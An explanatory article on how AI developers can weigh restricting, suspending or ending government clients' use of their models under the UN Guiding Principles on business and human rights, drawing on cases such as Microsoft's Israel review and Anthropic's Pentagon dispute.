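# When AI Developers Should Restrict or End Government Use of Their Models

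## What is responsible exit, and who takes part in a government AI deployment?

Responsible exit, also called responsible disengagement, means ending or narrowing a business relationship because of human rights abuse, after weighing and reducing the harm that leaving may do. Much of the practical guidance concerns supply chains, where a clothing brand or a supermarket must decide whether to keep buying from a factory. *Responsible Disengagement*, a guide from the Ethical Trading Initiative (a British alliance of companies, trade unions and charities), covers both partial and full withdrawal and treats exit as a last resort. A company that sells AI to a government is the supplier rather than the buyer, and the possible abuse is in how its customer uses the product.

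An AI developer may learn from the press that an intelligence agency might be using its model to sort civilians' intercepted phone calls. OpenAI faced a similar report in February 2025. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that the Israeli military was buying OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages gathered through mass surveillance, and that staff could then check the results against the army's targeting systems. In March 2024, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

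OpenAI answered that it had no partnership with Israel's military. That is compatible with the finding, since the military was buying from Microsoft. The reporters could not tell from the data which OpenAI models the military used. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on bad machine translation from Arabic, while the military said that its analysts examine proposed targets independently and that AI had often helped it minimize civilian casualties. A developer facing such a story has to find out how much of it is true and what part it played, then decide whether to press the client, restrict the service or end it.

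### The parties

The developer trains the model and writes the usage policy, which sets general rules for what customers may do with the model. A cloud company rents out computing power and storage, and often sells other firms' models alongside its own services. An integrator is a contractor that builds a model into a larger system, such as a program that merges phone records and satellite images for analysts. The state client is the government body that uses the result, such as an army unit, a police force or a welfare office. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, develops the Gemini models and, with Amazon, supplies cloud computing to Israel under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus.

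A deployment also involves the people on whom the client uses the system. A woman in Gaza whose call ends up in a military archive has no contract with the developer, the cloud company or the integrator. She probably does not know which model translated her words, and she has no account from which to file a complaint. BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, has worked on this problem in its human rights assessments. In *Applying the UNGPs to Technology*, it asks whether an AI vendor should require its buyer to set up a reporting channel or run one itself, and how vendors, integrators and customers should divide the duty of remedy. BSR says these questions still need exploring.

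Companies often hear the affected people's side from journalists or their own employees. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked *The Guardian* for its reporting on Israeli surveillance because the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

### How a model reaches a state client

The most direct route is through the developer's own product. An agency opens accounts on a chat service or connects its software to the model through the developer's programming interface. The Pentagon has a variant of this, an internal portal that offers several companies' products. The Pentagon announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini there, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military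 gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that OpenAI's product was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing.

An agency can buy access to a model through a commercial cloud, much as it buys storage. The Israeli military got access to OpenAI's models this way. The agency's contract is with the cloud company, and the developer may never speak to the agency.

An integrator licenses a model, builds it into its own software and sells the finished system, so the analysts who use it may see only the integrator's name. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, sells systems of this general type to governments. Mednick and colleagues report that it has a "strategic partnership" to provide AI for Israel's war efforts, but they do not trace any one developer's model into those systems.

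Governments also run models on classified networks, some of which have no connection to the public internet. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). The eight were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The government normally holds the usage records on classified networks, and a developer's employees need security clearances to see them.

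Finally, an agency that has a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model on its own machines. The German broadcaster DW reports that Reflection, one of the eight companies, makes open-source AI. Reflection has a formal agreement with the Pentagon, but an agency that downloads published weights doesn't have to tell the developer anything.

A developer's ability to see what the client is doing, and to stop it, shrinks roughly in this order. The same happens with ordinary software. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its programs on their own servers, or what happens in the Israeli defense ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. Its May 2025 finding of "no evidence" of harm to people in Gaza therefore covered neither those servers nor that cloud.

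### What a company can do short of leaving, and how it can leave

A company with concerns about a state client can respond in at least eight ways, listed below from the mildest to the most complete separation.

| Response | What the company does | What the client keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Private pressure | Asks questions or objects behind closed doors | The full service |
| Public pressure | Objects openly, alone or with other companies | The full service |
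| New conditions | Makes further service depend on limits or checks | The service, within those limits |
| Refusal to sign | Turns down a new contract, a renewal or a term | Whatever earlier contracts still cover |
| Suspension | Switches a service off while questions remain open | A chance of getting it back |
| Partial withdrawal | Ends some services, or service to one unit | The rest of the relationship |
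| Termination | Ends the whole relationship | Nothing from this company |
| Sale of a business unit | Sells the part that serves the client | Often the same service from a new owner |

The last row shows that separation doesn't guarantee relief. A company that sells its surveillance business has completely ended its own involvement, but the people under surveillance may notice no change.

Real decisions do not always fit one row. In September 2025 Smith told employees that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" a set of cloud storage and AI services to a unit within Israel's defense ministry. This was a partial withdrawal, since Microsoft's cybersecurity work for the country continued. Microsoft's later *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* also calls the step a suspension and adds that the ministry had an opportunity to show that its use complied with the terms of service.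 A company can also decide request by request, as Microsoft did in the weeks after October 7, 2023, when it approved some of the Israeli government's requests for emergency help to rescue hostages and denied others.

Sometimes the government client ends the deployment. DefenseScoop reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, fell into a contract dispute with the Pentagon over ethical constraints on AI in warfare and national surveillance. As of September 2026, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Although Anthropic chose its position on the terms, the government chose to migrate, so it would be misleading to count the migration as a withdrawal by Anthropic.

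Divestment by an investor is different again. A pension fund that sells its shares in a cloud company ends its own connection with whatever the company's clients do, but the contracts stay in force, the servers keep running and somebody else owns the shares. Before it sells, an investor can influence the client indirectly by questioning the company's management, voting at shareholder meetings and joining with other investors. Investors also have responsibilities of their own. Privacy International's *United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* recounts that in 2018 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, called on investors to examine the human rights effects of their holdings and to press the companies they invest in to do the same.

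### Why a state is an unusual client

When a government promises to use a model for lawful purposes, it promises to follow rules that it makes and can amend, and that its own lawyers interpret first. Courts may correct those interpretations, but Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, observes that judges in many democracies tend to defer to the executive on national security. Berger sees this as a reason for technology companies to act as a check. He also asks how well placed they are to judge national security programs, and argues that they owe it to the public both to refuse abusive surveillance and not to shut down programs that are lawful and justified. An elected government can fairly claim an authority to decide these matters that no private customer has.

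A government can also keep facts about its use of AI secret. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights heard in its consultations that states deploy AI for defense and intelligence "with minimal, if any, transparency" (*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment*, 2025). Some of this secrecy has a legal basis. The Council of Europe's convention on AI exempts national security and defense, and the European Union's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from listing their high-risk systems in a public database.

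Outsiders who want to judge whether a developer is asking enough of its government client usually do not know what their contract says. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, explains that the news outlet *The Intercept* sued to obtain records of the US military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, learned through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a request.

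A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can take its business elsewhere, as a private customer can, but it can also bar the supplier from public contracts, withhold licenses, open investigations or change the law. In the United States, for example, the government can designate a supplier a supply chain risk, which excludes its products from covered government systems on security grounds. A supplier therefore has reason to keep its objections quiet, and its silence is poor evidence that it has none.

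The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights lists health, education, welfare, transport and the courts among the areas where governments deploy AI, along with policing and surveillance. People depend on many of these services, and a developer that cuts off a whole government to stop a wiretapping program may also interrupt benefit payments. Services people depend on can also be high-risk uses of AI. A June 2026 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights puts welfare administration in the same high-risk group as law enforcement, border management and military uses, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. The High Commissioner recommends that states refrain from deploying AI in such settings where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks.

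### The UN Guiding Principles and due diligence

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the standard that companies, governments and campaigners most often cite in these disputes. The principles grew out of John Ruggie's work as a special representative of the UN Secretary-General from 2005 to 2011 (Ruggie, 2011). The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed all 31 of them on June 16, 2011. They have three parts. States have a duty to protect people from abuse by others, including businesses. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to them and dealing with the harms in which they are involved. Victims should have access to remedy through courts or other complaint bodies. Remedies can include apologies, compensation and guarantees of non-repetition, according to Shift, a nonprofit that publishes the principles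 with their commentary. The principles create no new obligations in international law, although Privacy International points to French and German statutes that build on them. A company's responsibility goes beyond complying with national law and continues even when a state neglects its own duties, which matters when that state is the customer.

To meet this responsibility, a company needs human rights due diligence, a continuing process that Principle 17 divides into four steps. The company assesses actual and potential harms to people's rights, acts on its findings to prevent harm, tracks whether the action works, and tells others what it has done. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, which covers dangers to the company, this process must also cover dangers to other people. It should start as early as possible, because how a company structures a contract can already raise or lower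 the risk.

The developer in the intercepted-calls case would first establish which agency has access, through whose account, and whose calls are being fed into the model. It might then ask the cloud company to investigate or restrict the account, check later whether the practice had stopped or moved to another supplier's model, and publish what it had found and done. Principle 18 also calls for consulting the people affected, but a developer can hardly consult the targets of a secret program about it. For such cases, the United Nations commentary suggests consulting independent experts and human rights defenders instead, though even those who know the region well may know nothing about the program.

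The principles cover government customers, since the commentary to Principle 13 counts state bodies among a company's "business relationships". But their chapter on states mostly treats the government as a buyer that can demand better conduct from its suppliers. A later report to the UN Human Rights Council likewise says the state "holds significant leverage" over companies when it buys technology. A developer that challenges an intelligence agency is instead trying to influence its own customer, which has the primary legal duty to uphold human rights. BSR's *Four Priorities for the Tech Sector* anticipated part of this difficulty a month after the Council's vote. It warned that government customers can use the same product in good and bad ways, and that some of the industry's most important effects on human rights would probably arise where a company has "influence but not control".

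## What do the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company linked to state abuse?

How a company should respond to a state client's abuse depends on how closely the company is involved. Under Principle 13, a company can cause or contribute to harm through its own activities, or its products and services can be directly linked to harm through a business relationship. The commentary that Shift publishes sets out different duties for each degree of involvement.

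| Degree | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own acts or omissions bring about the harm | Stop or prevent the harm; take part in remedy |
| Contribute | Its own acts or omissions help another party do the harm | Stop or prevent its contribution; use its leverage against the harm that remains; take part in remedy |
| Directly linked | It has not contributed, but a client or partner does harm through its product or service | Use or build leverage; weigh whether to end the relationship; it may help with remedy but need not provide it |

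An AI developer rarely causes a government's abuse on its own. It would if, for example, its staff trained a model on medical records that a health ministry had sent them for another purpose. More often, the question is whether the developer is contributing to the abuse or is only linked to it.

Suppose a border agency opens an account with a cloud company and uses a general-purpose model to summarize asylum seekers' private messages. The model's developer has never heard of the agency. The developer is directly linked to the harm because its model plays a part in it, but it did nothing to adapt the model to this use, so on these facts alone it has not contributed to the harm.

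However, not knowing about an abuse only partly excuses a company. A report to the UN Human Rights Council says technology companies should anticipate harm from the use of their products, such as a state's extrajudicial surveillance, because most of the harm comes from use. OHCHR B-Tech's *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), from the UN human rights office's technology project, extends the search for risks to sales, licensing and contracts. No developer can investigate every account, but the commentary to Principle 17 lets a company with very many business relationships start where the risk is greatest. An AI developer would therefore look into security agencies before school boards.

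A developer that fine-tunes a model for a police watch-list, by contrast, will normally know what the tool is for, because fine-tuning is extra training for a particular task. There may be no abuse if the list holds people wanted under court warrants, but if it holds journalists or members of an ethnic minority, the developer contributes to the abuse by helping to build the means of persecuting them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights has received reports of facial recognition in China that identifies dissenters and ethnic minorities, and of AI that identifies human rights defenders in India and the Philippines. The case is harder to judge if the list began with murder suspects and the police later added protest organizers. The developer's responsibility then depends largely on whether it had reason to expect the change and on what it does when it finds out.

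Suppose a newspaper credibly reports that a security service uses a model to choose people for detention without charge, and the developer's engineers keep fixing errors and raising usage limits for that service. Each fix or increase after the report is the company's own act, and the company knows what it may support. If the report is true, the company is contributing to the abuse, even if the original sale was innocent.

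### When inaction becomes contribution

A company can also go from being linked to abuse to contributing to it by doing nothing, because the commentary to Principle 13 counts omissions among a company's activities. A developer that could suspend an account, knows the account holder is using it for abuse, and leaves it open for months is making the abuse easier. The principles contain no test for when this happens. A sensible judgment would consider how credible the reports were, what the company could do, how long it waited, and whether the steps it took had any chance of working.

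The change matters because a company directly linked to abuse weighs several considerations and may decide to stay, while a company contributing to it should stop its contribution, whatever the contract is worth. Companies therefore have an incentive to describe themselves as merely linked, and perhaps to learn as little as possible about their clients.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found businesses trying to avoid responsibility for AI tools in this way. Its example is Spain's national football league, which was fined for allegedly failing to assess data protection before it introduced biometric identification in stadiums. The league answered that it was not responsible for processing the biometric data. A developer whose model runs inside an integrator's product could similarly argue that the integrator is responsible. But if the developer had good reason to check and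 chose not to, that is also an omission.

A 20-person start-up may have simpler procedures than Microsoft, but it has the same responsibility to respect human rights. Under Principle 14, a small company that can do severe harm needs measures proportionate to that harm.

### Principle 19 as a decision procedure

Principle 19 covers what a company does once it has found a problem. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 19*, a page from a website that tracks governments' plans on business and human rights, reproduces the principle with its commentary. For a directly linked company, the commentary amounts to a procedure:

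1. If the company has the leverage to prevent or reduce the harm, it should use it.
2. If it lacks leverage, it should look for ways to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with others.
3. If it cannot gain enough, it should consider ending the relationship, taking account of credible assessments of the harm that ending it could do to people's rights.

In the last step, the company "should consider ending" the relationship, which is weaker than a duty to leave. The decision depends on the company's leverage, how crucial the relationship is to the company, the severity of the abuse, and whether ending the relationship would itself harm people's rights. The more complicated the situation, the stronger the case for independent expert advice.

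Leverage is the ability to change what the wrongdoer does. A developer with a large government contract may have very little leverage if the agency can ignore its objections.

A relationship could be "crucial" if it provides a product or service that is essential to the company's business and for which there is no reasonable alternative source. *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, describes electronics companies' dependence on coltan, of which the Democratic Republic of the Congo has 70 percent of the world's known reserves. A government that buys AI provides money, which a developer can seek from other customers, so even a very large defense contract would seldom be crucial. The developer's relationship with its cloud company might be, if nobody else could supply enough computing power. Breaking with the cloud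 company altogether would then be hard, but the developer could still ask it to close one agency's account.

Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. A harm can rank high on one of these factors and low on another. If a welfare system wrongly delays payments to 10,000 families for a week, the ministry can repay most of them, although a family evicted in that week may not get its home back. If a targeting system picks the wrong house, it may kill five people, which no one can undo. Most people would call the second harm more severe, even though it affects far fewer people.

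The consequences of ending a service depend on what else the client uses it for, since one contract may cover both wiretaps and interpreting in hospitals.

According to the commentary, the more severe the abuse, the more quickly the company needs to see change before it decides whether to end the relationship. This guidance appears in the passage on crucial relationships, which are the hardest to end, so a company that could leave easily has little basis for taking longer.

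A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show its own ongoing efforts to reduce the harm. It should also be ready to accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences of the connection. The commentary to Principle 21 calls for formal reporting where there is a risk of severe harm, and independent verification can make that reporting more credible. An AI developer would want a dated record of what it asked the client, what the client answered and what changed in the use of the model, because saying only that it had raised concerns would not be enough.

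### The 2023 note on remaining and exiting

*Business and Human Rights in Challenging Contexts*, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in August 2023, distinguishes danger to the company from danger to people. A company that leaves under public pressure may improve its reputation, but people on the ground may be no better off. A responsible business takes that into account.

*Human rights due diligence in challenging contexts* (Joint ETIs, 2024), a note from four Nordic and British ethical trading alliances, describes three kinds of challenging context. The first is conflict, instability or systematic abuse, including abuse by the state. The second is national law that conflicts with human rights standards. In the third, the law is sound on paper, but weak enforcement, corruption or poverty limits the protection people get. In a warning that closely fits AI suppliers, the Ethical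 Trading Initiative draws on the note to say that a company may face concerns about complicity if its products play a part in violations or if it has relationships with state agencies that commit them.

UNEP Finance Initiative's *Responsible exit considerations* (2024), a United Nations partnership's summary for banks and investors, highlights what the office wants companies to consider before they leave. They should look for ways to increase their leverage, check whether the client has had a reasonable time to put things right, and study the effects of leaving, including indirect ones such as lost jobs. The client should get less time if the harm is severe or continuing.

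The Joint Ethical Trading Initiatives (ETIs) worry that companies will find difficult countries too risky and leave. That worry comes from supply chains, where a clothing brand that abandons a factory may leave the workers whose rights it meant to defend without wages. The people an intelligence agency spies on do not usually depend on the spying for their income, so a company needs a different reason to stay, such as a real chance of changing the agency's conduct. The supply-chain reasoning does apply to a welfare office, because the people at risk from the system may also depend on it.

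### Heightened due diligence in conflict

Under the principle of proportionality, a company's due diligence should be more thorough when the risk is higher. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights uses this principle to derive a separate kind of due diligence for war, which the Guiding Principles themselves do not describe. Armed conflict most clearly calls for it, but conditions in a country at peace can too. The Working Group lists courts without independence, security forces outside civilian control and a history of atrocities. Warning signs include emergency laws, hate speech against a particular group, a government that mobilizes against such a group, and the expulsion of aid organizations or the press.

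Heightened due diligence adds a study of the conflict to the usual study of the company's effects on human rights. The company identifies the root causes of tension and what could set off violence. It also identifies the main actors, their motives and their capacity for harm, and works out how its product could change relations between the groups. An AI developer might find, for example, that its model transcribes the majority's language well but a minority's badly. If an army used the model, the transcription errors could cause more people in the minority to be wrongly suspected and worsen an existing grievance.

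An issue that looks minor by the usual measures of severity may therefore need attention first if it is likely to fuel the fighting. The panel also says a business cannot be neutral in a conflict, because its presence has effects even if it takes no side.

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, also imposes duties on companies, and on individual managers and staff, whose activities are closely linked to a conflict. Military, logistical or financial support may be enough to create such a link, even far from the battlefield and even if the company did not intend to support either side. The International Committee of the Red Cross says it is hard to determine which activities are linked closely enough. A developer that maintains a target-selection tool is presumably much closer to having such a link than one whose office assistant writes an army's leave notices.

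Under the commentary to Principle 23, companies in such places should treat the risk of complicity in gross abuses as a legal compliance issue. The decision would then go to a company's lawyers as well as its human rights staff.

### AI procurement, the OECD and the European Union

The 2025 report by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights is of limited help to developers. It notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies at every stage of an AI system's life, but it covers only states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. Sanchez-Graells (2025) also points out this limit in *UN WG on business and human rights' report on AI procurement*.

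Its account of government buyers is still useful to the companies that supply them. Public officials often lack the time and the technical and human rights knowledge to examine a vendor's claims. Most analysis of harm from government AI has come after the harm, as with a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud, and people usually cannot opt out of a public service. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that the agency has already checked for abuse.

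The panel also wrote that some AI systems are "fundamentally incompatible with human rights" and called for discussion of when not to develop or deploy AI at all. It observed that current legislation sets no absolute limits. The European Union's AI Act even allows companies to export systems that it bans within the EU.

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, which governments address to companies, are more explicit about leaving. *Commentary Ch. II Paragraph 25*, published by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, gives the current wording. A company may continue the relationship while it works to reduce the harm, suspend it during that work or, as a last resort, disengage. Disengagement is appropriate if attempts at mitigation have failed, if the company considers mitigation unfeasible, or if the harm is severe enough. Any one of these is enough, so a company linked to very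 severe abuse need not try to mitigate it before leaving. Staying is often preferable if the company can show improvement over time or a realistic prospect of it.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 turns part of this thinking into law, but it offers little to people abused by governments using AI. On the sales side, it covers the distribution, transport and storage of a company's products, but not what customers do with them. Amendments in 2026 limited the directive to the largest companies and removed the duty to end a business relationship as a last resort, leaving suspension as the strongest step. Companies do not have to comply until 2029.

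### One case from beginning to end

Suppose an interior ministry buys access to a general-purpose model through a cloud company. A human rights group publishes documents indicating that the police feed social media posts into the model to list the organizers of peaceful protests. The police have arrested 40 of the 300 people listed, and several of those arrested say officers beat them. The ministry also uses the model to translate emergency calls.

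The developer first asks the cloud company whether the account exists and what the company can lawfully find out about how it is used. The developer also consults human rights defenders who know the country. If the cloud company confirms the account, the developer is directly linked to the abuse. If the developer then discovers that its own support staff helped the police write instructions for sorting the posts, it has contributed to the abuse and should stop that help before finishing the rest of the analysis.

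Arrests and beatings of peaceful protesters are grave, and nobody can undo a beating. Another 260 people on the list are still free, and some of them may be arrested if the developer delays. These facts support a deadline of days, or at most a few weeks. The developer gets only revenue from the ministry, so the relationship is not crucial.

The developer asks the ministry, through the cloud company, to stop compiling the list and to show that it has stopped. The ministry replies that the work is legal under national law, but the work could still violate human rights. To increase its leverage, the developer persuades the cloud company and another supplier to make the same demand, and the ministry refuses again.

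At this point the developer should consider ending the service, but doing so could also cut off translation for the emergency line. If the cloud company can separate the two accounts, the developer can have the police account closed and keep the translation running. If it cannot, the developer has to weigh the danger to people who call for an ambulance against the danger to people on the list. The principles give no formula for this. The developer might keep the service going for a short, fixed period while the emergency line finds another translator, but it would need to show why it chose that period and what it was doing for the protesters in the meantime. It would also need to watch for the police reopening their account under another department's name.

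### Can a company use the principles to stay indefinitely?

A skeptic can read the principles as permission never to leave, because they name no level of abuse at which a company must go and no date by which it must decide. *Should I stay or should I go* (2016), by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinationals, acknowledges that severe human rights violations have no clear-cut definition. The company also judges its own leverage, and one that wants to keep a contract will be inclined to conclude that it has some. A ministry could therefore keep a willing supplier for a decade by making one small concession a year.

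Governments have done little to tighten the rule. In a survey it has since archived, Global NAPs found no reference to Principle 19 in the national action plans of 17 out of 19 countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

The principles still limit how long a company can wait. Under the commentary, the more severe the abuse, the less time the company has, and two years of dialogue about killings is plainly too long. The company must also produce evidence for its decision to stay, and here the OECD wording is more demanding than the United Nations text. Principle 19 requires the company to demonstrate "ongoing efforts", which it could do indefinitely by sending letters, but the OECD's preference for staying depends on improvement or a realistic prospect of it. A company that knows of the abuse and keeps serving the government without taking effective action may become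 a contributor to the abuse. If it does, it must stop contributing and can no longer justify its contribution by the good it might do by staying.

These limits are strongest where the abuse is grave and public, and much weaker where it is moderate, disputed or classified, because outsiders cannot then check the company's account of its own efforts. The principles are also not binding, so no court enforces them. A developer could remove much of the doubt by writing down, when it first raises a concern, what change it expects and by when.

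### Legal liability after *Al Shimari v. CACI*

Some conduct that counts as contribution under the principles is also illegal. Most countries prohibit complicity in a crime, and a number of them can prosecute companies for it. According to the commentary to Principle 17, the weight of international criminal case law defines aiding and abetting as "knowingly providing practical assistance or encouragement that has a substantial effect" on a crime. Engineers who keep a detention system running after credible reports of torture could meet that definition. Good due diligence helps a company's defense, but according to the commentary, companies should not assume that it will fully absolve them.

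In the United States, *Al Shimari v. CACI* looked like a powerful precedent for a few months. CACI, a Virginia contractor, provided interrogation services to the US government at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Three former detainees sued the company in 2008. The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), which represents them, says theirs is the only lawsuit by victims of post-9/11 torture to have reached trial. In November 2024, a jury found CACI liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. It awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

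CACI has always denied involvement in any wrongdoing at the prison. In a statement quoted in ASIS International's *Legal Report April 2026* (2026), it said that no CACI employee had ever faced charges over the abuse and that courts-martial had punished the soldiers responsible.

On March 12, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict 2–1. The detainees had sued under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US federal courts for violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, in which members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement accused the networking company of helping China build a surveillance system that the authorities used to persecute them. The justices held that courts may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international norms. They left open only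 claims for three offenses recognized in the eighteenth century: piracy, violation of safe conducts and infringement of the rights of ambassadors.

Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026) recounts the detainees' argument that CACI's conduct resembled piracy. The Fourth Circuit rejected that argument in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026). On August 28, it vacated its March opinion and ordered the case dismissed, eliminating the $42 million award.

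AI suppliers and their critics should therefore not cite the March ruling as current law. The dismissal also does not clear CACI of the jury's findings, since the judges decided only that the statute gave the detainees no claim. Even if the verdict had stood, it would have been hard to apply to AI suppliers. CACI's people worked at the prison, and the claim was conspiracy, which is much harder to allege against a company that sold general software through a cloud account. The March majority had also relied on US control of Abu Ghraib to overcome the usual presumption that the statute does not apply abroad. The US would have no such control where a foreign ministry used an American model on its own territory.

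*Cisco* is the closer comparison for an AI developer, because it concerned technology sold to a government. It closes the main federal route by which foreign victims had tried to sue American companies for complicity in such abuse, but it does not make the conduct lawful everywhere. *Responsible Exit from Russia*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, reports that in 2022 the French cement company Lafarge was facing charges of complicity in international crimes during the Syrian civil war. In the United States, Congress could create a new right to sue, and state law may still offer one. In September 2026 the *Cisco* plaintiffs were arguing that the federal trial court could still hear their state-law claims.

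## How much influence does an AI developer have over a government client?

Because few courts are open to the victims, much depends on whether the developer can get its client to change. The developer can press or persuade officials, and it can use its control over the model, for example by closing an account. This ends the developer's own part in the abuse, but the agency may continue the abuse with another model. Weak leverage limits what a company can do about an abuse but does not reduce its responsibility, according to Peace Brigades International's *“Appropriate Action” and the use of Leverage* (2020), a fact sheet for human rights defenders.

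### Where leverage comes from

Shift sorts leverage into five types. One is traditional commercial leverage, which comes from ordinary sales tools such as contracts, audits and prices. For example, an AI developer could offer a police force a discount if it lets an auditor inspect its logs. Anthropic relied on its usage policy. The Pentagon's version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon used Claude on those terms until the fall of 2025, when it told Anthropic in talks about a new deployment to drop all restrictions.

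Broader business leverage covers less routine steps that a company can take alone. It can train the client's staff, appeal to international standards, or make sure all its departments give the client the same message. A developer's knowledge of its own model is especially useful, because officials who would resent a lecture on ethics may listen to a warning about errors. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later called the concerns "understandable" but still insisted on "all lawful uses". Shift thinks persuasion may change behavior more often than obligation does, but it did not work in this case.

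An AI developer can find it hard to present a single position to a government client when its sales team's income depends on the contract. *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a former Google DeepMind researcher's proposal for AI companies, predicts that Google's cloud division would push deals through any loophole in the rules.

A company can also act together with its business partners. Peace Brigades International calls collective action the most powerful way to increase leverage, noting that even clothing brands as large as H&M and Primark may buy only 5 percent of a factory's output. If all the leading AI developers refused to supply a tool for tracking dissidents, a government would find it much harder to replace any one of them. The developers would need legal advice first, since competition law can restrict agreements among rivals to refuse a customer.

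The Pentagon faced no such united front. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns, and eight companies later agreed to supply its classified networks. Much of the industry supported Anthropic in court, but filing a brief against punishing a competitor did not commit anyone to refusing the same contract. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from four technology trade associations and from employees of OpenAI and Google.

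Shift's remaining two types involve governments and civil society. In bilateral engagement, a company approaches other organizations separately, often because each has part of the solution. A developer investigating a foreign police force might get account records from a cloud company and victims' accounts from a local rights group, then ask its own government to raise the matter with the foreign ministry. In a multistakeholder collaboration, companies, governments and campaigners work out shared requirements, such as a common audit standard for police AI. These methods are slow, and they can fail when a program is classified, because the developer may not be free to tell a rights group what it knows.

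### What the developer controls on each route

The developer's control over the model depends mostly on whose computers run it. The table gives the usual position, which a contract can change.

| Route | What the developer can see | What it can block | Updates and suspension | What the client keeps afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Accounts and, where privacy terms allow, requests and answers | Single requests, kinds of use, whole accounts | Can do both at any time | Past answers and its own software |
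| Commercial cloud | Often only total usage; the cloud company knows the account holder | What the model refuses by training; the rest through the cloud company | Issues new versions; needs the cloud company to suspend one customer | The same cloud account, often with rival models in it |
| Integrator's product | The integrator's account, seldom the agency behind it | The integrator's access, which may serve many clients | Depends on who hosts the model | The integrator's product, perhaps with another model inside |
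| Disconnected network | Nothing, unless the client reports it | Only what the model refuses by training | Only with the client's cooperation | A working copy until somebody removes it |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Very little, since the client can retrain the model | Neither | The model, indefinitely |

A developer has the most control over a model it runs on its own service, but may still have trouble restricting one group of users. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to tell foreign nationals from Americans. A developer would have a similar problem if it could not tell a police intelligence unit from the traffic department on the same account.

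Intermediaries make it harder to identify the user. Technology vendors often rely on other firms to distribute, integrate and resell their products, and BSR notes that vendors may not fully know who buys the products or how customers use them. BSR therefore wants those firms to check for human rights risks as well. An integrator also has commercial reasons to avoid depending on one developer. After the US government turned against Anthropic in February 2026, one of the company's partners replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

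A developer has almost no control over a model after delivering it to a disconnected network. The Pentagon used Claude on classified cloud systems run by outside defense contractors. In April 2026, Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no visibility into those systems and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The California court later found it undisputed that Anthropic had no backdoor access to a deployed model. It also described the company's usage policy for military work as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means.

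A developer still decides before delivery how a model will behave. Judges on the federal appeals court in Washington asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). On September 25, the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national security functions, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

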